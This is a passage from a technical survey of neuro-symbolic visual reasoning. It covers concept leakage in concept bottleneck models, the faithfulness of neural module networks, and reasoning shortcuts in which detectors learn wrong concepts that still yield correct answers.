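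The fuzzy rules for "and" can be understood in the same way. For two facts with given probabilities, the minimum is right if they overlap as much as possible, the product if they are independent, and the Łukasiewicz rule if they overlap as little as possible. The minimum is therefore right for "red and red", which overlap completely, and the Łukasiewicz rule for "red and not red", which don't overlap at all. A designer who picks one rule for a whole DSL assumes that all its predicates are related in the same way.

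Visual concepts are rarely independent. For example, an object that is entirely red is not also blue. If an object scores 0.5 for Red and 0.5 for Blue, treating the two as independent gives a 25% chance that it is both and a 25% chance that it is neither.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) measured how much accuracy a concept bottleneck model can lose by predicting concepts independently. In such a model, one network predicts named concepts from the image, and a second predicts the label from those concepts. The task was to identify 200 species of birds using 112 concepts, such as wing colours and beak shapes. When the first network predicted the concepts independently, it got all 112 right on 68.0% of the test images. When it predicted them one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, it got all of them right on 81.4%, and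 accuracy on species rose from 79.5% to 81.7%. Some of the gain may come from the extra small network that the second version has for each concept. That version also needed more passes through the training data, and each pass took 83 seconds instead of 51.

In an executor's fixed semantics, the types, the order in which values pass from step to step, and the results for scores of exactly 0 and 1 follow from the ordinary meaning of the operations. The results for all other scores are fixed only in the sense that training doesn't change them. The designer chose them from several reasonable options, and a person who reads "red cube" in a program can't tell which option was used.

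### Leakage

A concept's score can also carry information about something other than that concept. *Leakage* occurs when this extra information affects the answer. Suppose the network for Red gives 0.7 to shiny red metal objects and 0.6 to matte red rubber ones, perhaps because highlights make the colour easier to recognise. Both scores are above 0.5, so the network classifies both kinds of object correctly. But a later step that responds to the difference can use the Red score to tell metal from rubber.

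Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and five from a set of images and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They then froze that network and trained a second one to decide from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The true values of both concepts were "no" for every image, so they gave no information about parity. Accuracy should have been 50% with the true values alone, but with the scores it was 69%.

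The researchers explain that a concept's score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for that concept. Images of a one and an eight are both on the "not a four" side, but at different distances. The score for "is a four" roughly followed the direction in which the images varied most, and position along that direction was enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy. The first network's training did not involve parity, so it did not reward encoding parity.

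Training both stages together does create an incentive for a concept's score to carry information beyond the concept itself. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) predicted the severity grade of osteoarthritis from knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. With joint training, a single predicted concept gave an error between 0.44 and 0.50. Using all ten predicted concepts only lowered the error to 0.42, so the score for any one concept carried nearly all of the model's information about the grade.

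*Measuring What Matters* (2026) estimates leakage by comparing how much a predicted concept reveals about the label with how much its true value reveals, then averaging the excess over the concepts. The excess was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector, and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant called ProbCBM. These figures come from one training run per model. A fourth model, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that several other designs also let image information bypass the concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the answer depends on the concepts.

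*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that accurate concepts do not rule out leakage. It measures leakage by comparing how well simple classifiers predict the label from the predicted concepts and from the true ones. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tests another measure, mainly on synthetic data, and finds that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. Leakage scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

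### Thresholds and operators without parameters

Thresholding removes the difference between scores of 0.7 and 0.6. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on datasets whose concepts were chosen to carry no information about the label. Models that used soft scores still reached high accuracy, and thresholding the scores reduced accuracy to about 50%.

Thresholds are less effective when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of digit images, so the concepts had no meaning for a person. They used either yes-or-no values or soft scores for these concepts to predict whether each digit was odd or even. With one random concept, accuracy was 56% for yes-or-no values and 59% for soft scores. With a hundred, the figures were 78% and 92%. A hundred meaningless yes-or-no values can still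 describe an image fairly well, so good accuracy after thresholding does not show that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

Thresholding modestly lowered classification accuracy in the bird experiments. The best soft model, with both stages trained together, identified 82.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 79.5% for the model with yes-or-no concepts. However, the soft model got all 112 concepts right on only 47.9% of the images, compared with 68.0% for the yes-or-no model. When Havasi and colleagues gave concept accuracy less weight in training, the soft model got all the concepts right on 0.1% of the images and still identified 82.1% of the birds. Correcting such a model's concepts by hand helped little, because a correction also erases the leaked information. The comparison between soft and yes-or-no models slightly favours thresholding, because the yes-or-no models had a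 larger second stage.

NS-CL's executor also limits leakage because minimum, maximum and sum have no parameters. The second stage of a concept bottleneck model learns to use small differences between scores, but these operations can't. If the network for Red gives 0.7 to metal objects and 0.6 to rubber ones, no later operation can learn to use that difference as a test for metal.

The detectors can still learn shortcuts, because they are trained through the executor and can adapt to it. If a scene has four objects and two are red, a score of 0.5 for every object gives the right count without identifying which objects are red. The softmax also responds to small differences. Two spheres that score 0.7 and 0.6 get weights of 0.61 and 0.39, so whatever raised the first score also helps determine which object "the sphere" refers to. And since NS-CL adds features of the whole image to each object,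 an object's score can depend on things elsewhere in the scene.

Thresholding after training closes the first two routes, but if the detectors have come to rely on them, answers that were right in training can become wrong. Operators without parameters also have a drawback when detectors are weak, because they can't use the rest of the question as context. Amizadeh and colleagues added a network to ∇-FOL that does this.

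## Whether a learned module does what its name says

NS-CL counts by summing, and training can't change that. In a neural module network, the program still determines which operations run and in what order, but most or all of the operations are trained networks. In the original version, training determines even what "count" computes.

Andreas and colleagues used five types of module. An attend module turns the image into a heatmap, with one set of weights for "red" and another for "circle". A re-attend module turns one heatmap into another, for words such as "above" and "not". A combine module merges two heatmaps, for "and" or "except". A measure module turns a heatmap into an answer, such as "yes" or a number. A classify module uses both a heatmap and the image to answer questions about colour or place. A grammatical parse of the question determines how the modules connect.

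The word attached to a module only selects which weights to load. The researchers call these labels "a notational convenience" and note that nothing requires the module for "and" to compute an intersection instead of a union or a difference. The module learns its function from training on images, questions and answers. Each word's weights are used in every question that contains the word, which favors a generally useful function, but that need not be the one the name suggests. The system also loses the logical guarantees of a fixed executor, such as the guarantee that "and" narrows things down.

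On SHAPES, a set of 244 yes-or-no questions about simple coloured shapes, the network answered 90.6% correctly, against 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. It still answered 89.7% of the longest questions correctly when they were left out of training. But the only evidence that the modules matched their names was a few example heatmaps. On real photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% scored by a recurrent network given only the question. The best version combined the modules with a recurrent network of this kind and scored 54.8%, so its answers came partly from outside the program.

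Later designers hand-coded some operations instead of training them. In the TbD network, presented in *Transparency by Design*, Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) computed And and Or as a minimum and a maximum because these operations "need not be learned", but they still trained a module for counting. Their first version reached 98.7% accuracy on CLEVR even though its heatmaps contained stray activity in the background, so high accuracy was possible with visibly imperfect intermediate outputs.

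### Scoring each module separately

Until 2020, researchers mostly judged modules by looking at examples. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) replaced this with a measure they called *module-wise faithfulness*, the degree to which each module's output matches what a person would expect from its name.

Their main test used NLVR2, in which a system sees two photographs and judges whether a sentence about them is true. The sentence "All the dogs are black" becomes the program

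```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

A detector proposes 36 boxes per photograph, and LXMERT, a pre-trained transformer, encodes the boxes and the words. The find module gives each box a probability of showing a dog, and the filter module should keep the boxes that show black dogs. Two other modules handle relations, for example by moving from a dog to its tongue. Hand-written formulas compute "and", "or" and "equal". The researchers supplied the correct program for every sentence, so a parsing error could not be mistaken for a module's error.

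Experts drew the boxes that each module should return for 536 examples. A box that a module chooses counts as correct if the module gives it a probability above 0.5 and it overlaps an expert's box by more than 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the proportion of chosen boxes that are correct, and recall is the proportion of the experts' boxes that the module found. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only if both are high. Subramanian and colleagues computed F1 for each example and averaged the results. The highest possible score was 0.89, because a module can only choose among the proposed boxes, and some objects had no suitable box.

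| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without a program | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Plain summation | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph counting | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph counting, decontextualised words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph counting, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph counting, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network was therefore also the least faithful. Most of the intermediate steps in its programs did not describe how it reached its answers.

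### When counting takes over the work of finding

The flexible counting module receives the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities. It weights the features by the probabilities, sums them and passes the result through trained layers. It can therefore learn to recognise the objects itself, in which case training does little to improve find and filter. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counting module still returned the correct number, three. When the researchers pooled all the examples instead of averaging over them, only about 7% of the boxes chosen by this model's modules were correct.

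Plain summation adds up the probabilities and ignores the features. If a count is too low, training can correct it only by raising the probabilities that the `find` and `filter` modules produce. Switching to plain summation alone raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28.

Summation also lowered accuracy by almost three points, partly because adding up box probabilities is a crude way to count objects. Several boxes may cover the same dog, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to a count of one even when there is no dog. Graph counting deals with both problems by treating the boxes as nodes in a graph and learning to merge overlapping ones and ignore improbable ones. It has fewer than 300 parameters and doesn't take the visual features as input. Accuracy was 1.2 points higher than with summation, and faithfulness stayed at 0.28.

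A simple, fixed operator forces the primitives to do more of the recognition, but it doesn't make them correct. Suppose a photograph shows a black dog and a white dog, and find[dogs] returns only the black one. For "All the dogs are black", both sums are 1, so the program wrongly returns true and training penalises the mistake. For "There is exactly one black dog", the same mistake gives the right answer, so training reinforces it. It is not surprising, then, that faithfulness with summation stayed far below the ceiling of 0.89.

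The scores depend on the scoring method. When the researchers averaged over individual uses of a module instead of over examples, the flexible model scored 0.39, summation 0.48 and the best model 0.55. When they stopped penalising boxes that partly overlapped the right object, the scores were 0.25, 0.34 and 0.62. The best model stayed ahead of the flexible one throughout, but its lead was 0.16 in the first case and 0.37 in the second.

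### When "dogs" already contains "black"

A module can also do another module's work because of how the system encodes words. LXMERT encodes each word in the context of the whole sentence, so the vector for "dogs" in "All the dogs are black" also reflects "black". The find module can then select black dogs directly, leaving the filter module nothing to filter out. This resembles the leakage through concept scores, except that the extra information is in the word's vector.

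In one example, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in a photograph. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the vector for "llamas" also encoded the word "eating", so the module was in effect searching for llamas that were eating, and there were none. To prevent this, they blanked out every word a module was not supposed to use, then computed its input. With these decontextualised words, the module found the llamas. Average faithfulness rose from 0.28 to 0.33, while accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

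The other remedy was to train find and filter on labelled boxes before the main task. The researchers took questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from GQA, whose photographs come with annotated objects, and trained the modules to choose the right boxes. This raised faithfulness to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. The two changes together raised it to 0.47.

Even in the best model, faithfulness varied greatly between words. The find module scored 0.71 on average for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. A module's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular program can be trusted. Labelling can't fix every module either. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023), which also trains modules on their expected outputs, acknowledges that these outputs are not available for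 every module.

### A module that bypasses the program

Subramanian and colleagues ran the same kind of test on text, using DROP, a set of questions about passages on football games and history. For "How long was the longest touchdown?", one module should find all the touchdowns and another should pick the longest. A find module here spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. For 215 questions, the researchers marked the stretches of text $s_1, \dots, s_N$ that each module should select, and measured its error as

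$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability on word $j$. Lower is better. If a passage mentions four touchdowns and find gives each a quarter of the probability, the error is 5.5, which is the lowest possible value for four stretches. If find gives 0.97 to the longest touchdown and 0.01 to each of the others, the error is 13.8, although the program still returns the right answer. Because the minimum depends on the number of stretches, these errors are useful for comparing models on the same questions but not as absolute grades.

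One of the available modules, extract-answer, predicts the answer directly from the question and the passage. A program can consist of this module alone, in which case the program explains nothing. Removing extract-answer lowered the system's answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8 and its faithfulness error from 9.5 to 6.9.

Bypassing the other modules with extract-answer also damages them. They get no training from questions for which the parser selects extract-answer, while the text encoder that all the modules share learns to do the reasoning internally. The bypass does improve accuracy, because some questions need operations that the designer didn't provide. The same tradeoff arises in later systems whose programs can send a whole question to a general question-answering model.

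On DROP, faithfulness sometimes improved without a loss of accuracy. A version trained on 4,000 questions with programs scored 65.3 F1 with a faithfulness error of 11.2. Adding automatically derived labels for the numbers and dates that some modules should find reduced the error to 6.5 and raised F1 slightly, to 65.7.

The paper also tests a version without the modules for sorting and comparing, which forces the `find` module to pick out the longest touchdown itself. It reports that faithfulness deteriorated to 8.4 (lower is better). That score is worse than the labelled version's 6.5 but better than 11.2, so the claim that faithfulness deteriorated holds only if the labelled version is the right comparison.

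### Whether faithful modules generalise better

A module that does exactly what its name says should also work in programs unlike those in training. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 in three ways. They trained on short programs and tested on long ones, trained on programs with at most one filter and tested on programs with several, and trained on programs that never combined filters with relations and tested on programs that did. The more faithful models did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

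The result was very different on DROP, where the researchers trained the system on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on questions about minimums and "less than", supplying the correct programs. It scored 32.3 F1 without labels for its modules' outputs and 78.3 F1 with them.

The difference probably comes from what the new questions require. If find has learned to return only the longest touchdown, no later module can recover the shortest one from its output. On NLVR2, the flexible counting module receives the photographs' features and can compensate for bad outputs from find, including in longer programs. The most faithful NLVR2 model scored only 0.47, so the experiment did not test what accurate modules would do.

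A follow-up on DROP supports this explanation. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, observed that find often returned only the longest or shortest field goal when the question asked for one of these. They paired questions that share a step, such as "How many field goals were scored?" and "What was the shortest field goal?", and trained find to return the same output for both, without labels for what that output should be. The faithfulness error fell from 46.3 to 13.0 (apparently on a different scale from the 2020 figures), and answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5. On questions that needed unfamiliar combinations of arithmetic steps, F1 rose from 29.5 to 47.2.

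Consistency helped only when enough different operations shared the same step. In a smaller experiment, the researchers linked questions to a constructed question such as "What were the field goals?", for which they gave no answer. When they did this only for questions about maximums and counts, find could satisfy the requirement by returning the longest field goal each time, and the error fell only from 110.4 to 99.2. Adding questions about minimums prevented this, because the longest and shortest field goals are usually different. The error fell to 25.9, and F1 on counting questions rose from 36.2 to 58.8. Find came closer to its intended meaning because its output had to work for a variety of fixed operations. The general problem is to determine when correct answers leave only one possible meaning for a module.

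*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) offers some theory on why wiring alone is insufficient. It analyses simplified linear networks on tasks with two possible solutions. In one example, an agent has to reach one of eight objects, which differ in size, shape and colour and each have a unique position. A network can learn a rule based on the three features, which carries over to new objects, or memorise a response for each position. Ordinary networks trained by gradient descent never learned the pure feature rule, and modular networks could learn it only if their modules completely separated the features from the positions. By analogy, a find module whose input contains the whole sentence, or a counting module that receives the photograph, lacks the separation that would make it specialise.

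### Measurements since 2020

The 2020 scores are outdated as a measure of absolute quality because they come from modules built on LXMERT and a detector of that period. Current vision models would probably find more objects such as safety pins. But the causes that Subramanian and colleagues identified do not depend on weak vision. A better model may be even more able to do a later module's work or infer the answer from context.

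More recent measurements mostly concern single vision-language models that call image tools, such as cropping, before they answer. A crop is an intermediate output that a person can check, even though these models are not module networks. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models on V*, a benchmark that requires finding a small object in a large photograph. Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a crop that contained the object in question. The test was lenient in that one suitable crop was enough, and another model, GPT-4o, did the judging. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that DeepEyes's crops were often too small to be informative, while Pixel-Reasoner's included a lot of irrelevant content.

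Hou and colleagues attribute the poor crops to training that rewards the final answer, or the use of a tool, without checking what the tool returned. Module networks have much the same weakness when they learn only from answers, and the remedy is similar too. Hou and colleagues gave their own model an extra reward whenever a crop showed something relevant to the question, and they report many more faithful crops with no loss of accuracy.

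A correct crop can still be irrelevant to the answer. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tests for this by replacing every crop with a black image. Several strong models stayed accurate on earlier benchmarks, so they evidently didn't need the crops. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, still answered 84% of one set correctly. On VisualNeedle's own questions, which involve small details in crowded scenes, it scored 13.33% with black crops and 48.00% with real ones. Whether a model relies on its intermediate outputs therefore depends on the questions as well as the model.

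*See2Think* (2026) separately scores whether a visual operation targets relevant evidence, whether its result matches the request, and whether later reasoning uses that result. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) replaces a model's first crop with one that either shows the target or does not, then checks whether the model correctly reports which it received.

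Direct measurement is still uncommon for programs that call separate vision models. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey, describes most existing checks as indirect because they test whether the answer is right, the code runs or the tool calls follow an expected pattern. A program can pass all of these checks while handing irrelevant evidence from one step to the next. Researchers also inspect intermediate steps to explain failures. *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), for instance, attributes 58% of the errors in a preliminary evaluation to faulty program logic. But a breakdown of errors leaves out cases in which a module was wrong and the answer was right, which made up much of the problem in module networks.

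## How far correct answers determine what a predicate means

Suppose the executor is fixed and correct, every program correctly expresses its question, and the detectors are trained only from final answers. Training then rewards any set of detectors that produces the right answers. Detectors that match their names will do this, but other sets may too, and the answers can't distinguish between them.

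In the August 2026 revision of their overview of symbol grounding, Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car. A network predicts two concepts from the camera image, "pedestrian" and "red light". Under a fixed rule, the car stops if either is present and otherwise goes. The training data contain only images and correct actions. A network could predict a red light whenever the image shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never predict a pedestrian. The car would still stop exactly when it should. More training images would not expose the mistake, because this network and a correct one lead to the same action on every possible image.

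The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network. Suppose an ambulance uses the same detectors with a new rule that lets it pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. A pedestrian steps onto the road, the network reports only a red light, and the ambulance drives on. Even in the ordinary car, anyone who checks why it stopped for a pedestrian will find a red light listed as the reason.

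### Concept remappings and reasoning shortcuts

A *concept remapping* is the function from the true concept values to the values that the trained network reports. If $g$ stands for the true values in an image and $\alpha$ for the remapping, the network reports $\alpha(g)$. The intended remapping is the identity, which leaves every value as it is. If $\beta(g)$ is the answer that the fixed rules give for the values $g$, a remapping fits the training data when

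$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong grounding of the concepts that still gives the right answers under the fixed rules. Its remapping therefore satisfies this condition but is not the identity. The faulty driving network is an example.

| True values | Reported values | Action |
|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go |
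| red light only | red light only | stop |
| pedestrian only | red light only | stop |
| both | red light only | stop |

The driving rule allows many other shortcuts. Three of the four combinations lead to "stop", and a remapping can send each of them to any of the three without changing the action. "Neither" must map to itself, because no other combination leads to "go". So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings preserve the action, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

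Sums of handwritten digits have the same problem. Suppose a network reads one digit at a time, the executor adds the two readings, and the training data consist of two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. There are ten ways to read the 4 and the 5 so that they add to nine, and six ways to read the 3 and the 2 so that they add to five, so 60 combined readings fit the training data, of which one is correct.

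### Counting the shortcuts

The operation XOR takes two binary digits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the training data contain all four pairs and the network reads both digits of a pair together. The pairs 00 and 11 both have the answer 0, so the network can output either 00 or 11 for each, which gives 2² possibilities. The pairs 01 and 10 have the answer 1 and give another 2². Therefore, 2² × 2² = 16 of the 256 possible remappings fit the training answers, and 15 of these are shortcuts. One shortcut outputs 00 for both 00 and 11, and 01 for both 01 and 10, so every answer is right even though the network no longer distinguishes pairs that look quite different.

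The number falls sharply if the same network reads each digit separately. Such a network can treat a digit in only four ways: keep it, flip it, always report 0 or always report 1. Always reporting the same value makes the two digits of every pair look equal, which gives the wrong answer for 01. Flipping always gives the right answer, because two digits differ exactly when their opposites differ. Flipping is therefore the only shortcut left, and more two-digit XOR examples cannot remove it.

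A small change to the rule removes the ambiguity. If the executor adds the two digits, flipping both changes 0 + 0 = 0 into 1 + 1 = 2. XOR on three digits, which returns 1 when the number of ones is odd, also rules out the flip, because flipping all three digits turns an odd number of ones into an even number.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a general formula for the case in which the network can produce any remapping and the training data contain every combination. If $n_y$ combinations have the answer $y$, the number of remappings that fit is

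$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y}.$$

For sums of two digits from 0 to 9, the formula gives about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ ways to read the 100 pairs of digits and still get every sum right. If one network reads each digit separately, there is only one way, because a network that reads every 7 the same way can only get 7 + 7 = 14 right by reading it as 7, and the same goes for every other digit.

The researchers then tested whether trained networks learn shortcuts even when the data are complete. They used three systems that combine networks with rules: DeepProbLog, which computes with probabilities, Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic, and the Semantic Loss, which penalises a network during training for breaking the rules. For each system, they collected 30 runs that fitted the training answers almost perfectly. Every run on three-digit XOR had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of runs on digit sums.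 No run learned a shortcut when the networks processed the digits separately.

It makes sense that all three systems were affected. Executors that give the same answers on definite values share every shortcut in which the detectors output definite values, so a designer can't avoid these shortcuts by replacing Boolean rules with fuzzy or probabilistic ones.

### When the grounding is identifiable

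The counting theorem also covers tasks with incomplete data and restricted networks. The number of shortcuts is the number of remappings that the network can produce and that give the right answer for every combination of true concept values in the training data, minus one for the identity. The theorem assumes that each image determines its concept values, that these values alone determine exactly one right answer, and that the executor's rules correctly describe how the answer depends on them.

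The assumption about images is doubtful for photographs. If people disagree about whether a rust-coloured van is red, a network has no single true value of "red" to recover for that van.

The count includes only remappings that always report one definite combination for the same true values. A network can also spread its probability over several combinations, so a count of zero does not by itself exclude every shortcut. The identifiability theorem therefore also assumes *extremality*: if the network divides its probability between two combinations that lead to different answers, the executor must give its top answer a lower probability than it would for the better of the two combinations alone. When extremality and the other assumptions hold and the count is zero, every network that fits the training answers perfectly recovers the true concepts on the kind of images it was trained on. The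 grounding is then *identifiable*, meaning that no other grounding fits the training answers perfectly.

Probabilistic executors satisfy extremality. If a network assigns probability one half to the digit pair (0, 1) and one half to (0, 2), the executor returns a sum of 1 or 2 with equal probability, which is less certain than either definite reading. NS-CL's Count operation adds up scores and does not satisfy extremality. If a network is evenly split between "none of the four objects is red" and "all four are red", it gives each object a score of 0.5, and Count returns exactly two, as if two objects were clearly red. A count of zero would therefore not be enough to guarantee NS-CL's grounding.

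The identifiability theorem also assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Marconato and colleagues describe a result that allows for some error, for networks that read each of $k$ inputs separately. It applies if, when all the inputs have the same value, the rules give a different answer for each such value. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different sums, but XOR on two digits does not, because 00 and 11 both give 0. When the condition holds, the concept error shrinks only in proportion to the $k$-th root of the answer error, so for two digits, an answer error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of the order of 10%.

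### What the answers determine in NS-CL

The self-driving car has a single rule, whereas a question-answering system runs a different program for each kind of question. To go uncorrected in training, a wrong grounding would have to give the right answer in all of these programs. For NS-CL, which Mao and colleagues trained on 100,000 questions, it would have to give the right answer to every question.

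NS-CL also benefits from having colour and shape words as answers. The program for "What is the colour of the cube?" ends with a Query operation, which returns a colour word and uses the same vector for Red as Filter does. If the network swapped red and green, the system would call a red cube green, so a single question of this kind can expose the swap. The driving task lacks this check because "red light" and "pedestrian" are never answers.

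However, some exchanges can leave every answer about a scene correct. Suppose a scene contains a red cube and a green sphere, and the network exchanges red with green and cube with sphere. It then describes the cube as a green sphere and the sphere as a red cube. Asked for the colour of the cube, the executor picks out the sphere and returns "red", which is correct. The system answers every question about colour and shape correctly because it still finds one "red cube" and one "green sphere", although it applies each description to the wrong object. If the network also reverses left and right, the system answers questions about position correctly too. Philosophers have made a similar argument about language in general.

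If the network swaps its descriptions of red cubes and green spheres, it labels the cube in a scene containing only a red cube as a green sphere, and the system wrongly answers that there are no cubes. The swap can go undetected only if every training scene has as many red cubes as green spheres, which is very unlikely across thousands of varied scenes. This helps explain NS-CL's near-perfect accuracy on object properties.

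Accuracy was lower for spatial relations. Mao and colleagues explain that CLEVR has no questions that directly ask how two objects are positioned, so the network learns words such as "left" only indirectly. To answer "How many cubes are behind the sphere?", for example, the executor finds the objects behind the sphere, keeps the cubes and counts them. If the Behind network misclassifies a cylinder, the count doesn't change, because the Filter step keeps only cubes. And if all the cubes are behind the sphere, a network that classifies every pair of objects as Behind also gives the right count.

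Over many scenes, questions about cubes, cylinders and spheres test the relation "behind" on every kind of object, so a consistently wrong version of it will eventually cause wrong answers. But each answer reveals little about the relation. A question such as "Is the cube behind the sphere?", in a scene with one of each, would test it much more directly.

### Symmetric rules and missing combinations

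Shortcuts have two causes, which call for different remedies. The bit flip and the confusion of pedestrians with red lights come from rules that treat different values alike, so they persist even if the training data contain every combination. Other shortcuts, such as the 60 readings for the two digit sums, persist only because the data lack the combinations that would rule them out. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 forces the network to read 5 as 5, which then determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

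The objects in the training scenes can cause the same problem. If every cube in those scenes is blue and every other object is red, a network for Cube that responds to the colour blue gives the right answer every time in training but fails on a red cube. Varying the programs doesn't help, because Filter(Cube) and Filter(Blue) return the same objects in every training scene.

Mao and colleagues report that NS-CL generalises well on CLEVR-CoGenT, which tests models on new combinations of attributes. But if an object's shape could be inferred from its colour in training, the network could not have learned to recognise shape from correct answers alone. The design of the network or some additional training must have helped.

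In the MNIST-EvenOdd experiment, Marconato and colleagues measured how well networks ground their concepts when combinations are missing from training. The networks learned to add handwritten digits from 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Eight pairs contained two even digits, as in 0 + 6 = 6, and eight contained two odd digits, as in 1 + 5 = 6. All the networks processed the digits separately.

The training sums link all the even digits, so choosing a reading for 6 determines the readings of 0, 2, 4 and 8. Six choices keep all five readings between 0 and 9. The odd digits also have six possible sets of readings, which makes 36 combinations in total. (The paper gives 7 × 7, but its equations allow only 6 × 6.) One combination is correct, and the other 35 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps each digit with the one five places away (0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9) and still gets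 every training sum right.

The table gives the F1 scores on the test set as percentages, averaged over ten runs. In each cell, the first number is for the sums and the second for the individual digits. The rows after the first add one or more of the remedies explained below.

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
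| With reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| With an entropy term | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| With labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| With entropy and labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| With all three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

When trained only on sums, two of the systems added almost perfectly but misread almost every digit. Random guessing would get about one digit in ten right, so digit accuracy this close to zero means the networks had learned consistent but wrong readings.

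The gap was smaller but still large on real driving scenes. The researchers trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of frames from driving videos, to choose among four actions using 21 yes-or-no concepts. It scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. When the training data also included concept labels, its concept score rose to 60.5 and its action score fell to 68.2. A network trained directly on the concept labels reached only 60.3 on the concepts, so many of them are hard to recognise. Better grounding could close the gap of about 21 points between 39.4 and that score.

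### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In MNIST-EvenOdd, labels for 4 and 9 should be enough in theory, because identifying 4 determines the other even digits and identifying 9 determines the other odd ones, but these labels helped little on their own (see the table). The theorems describe networks that fit all the training data perfectly, and gradient descent did not find such a network until the researchers added another remedy.

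Labelling also takes a lot of work, especially when a network processes all the concepts together. Such a network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still be wrong about the rest, so excluding every shortcut may require labels for every combination, of which there are about 2.1 million with 21 yes-or-no concepts. Pretrained models can supply labels with little human effort, but Marconato and colleagues warn that they make mistakes even on basic concepts. Another way to reduce the work is to label a few typical examples of each concept, called prototypes, and classify new images by their similarity to them. In theory this can exclude as many shortcuts as full labelling, provided the network's features place the examples of each concept in a separate cluster.

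Another remedy is to train on several tasks that share the same concepts, so that a grounding has to give the right answers for all of them. The two digit sums from earlier, 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, show how much the choice of tasks matters.

| Training answers | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sums | 60 |
| Sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sums and products | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Sums and products allow more than the intended reading, contrary to what the 2026 overview states. Exchanging 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither result, because the order of the digits does not matter in addition or multiplication. The comparison depends on order, so it removes this symmetry.

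With better-chosen examples, sums and products together are enough to determine how a network reads the digits. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues used the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The sums also fit a network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. The products allow any reading of the 2, since zero times any digit is zero. Together, the sums and products allow only the correct reading. Networks trained on the sums alone scored 0 on the digits, those trained on the products alone scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both scored at least 98.

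Visual question answering provides several tasks automatically, because each type of question is a task that uses the same concepts. For the driving rule, someone would have to invent more tasks and collect answers for them.

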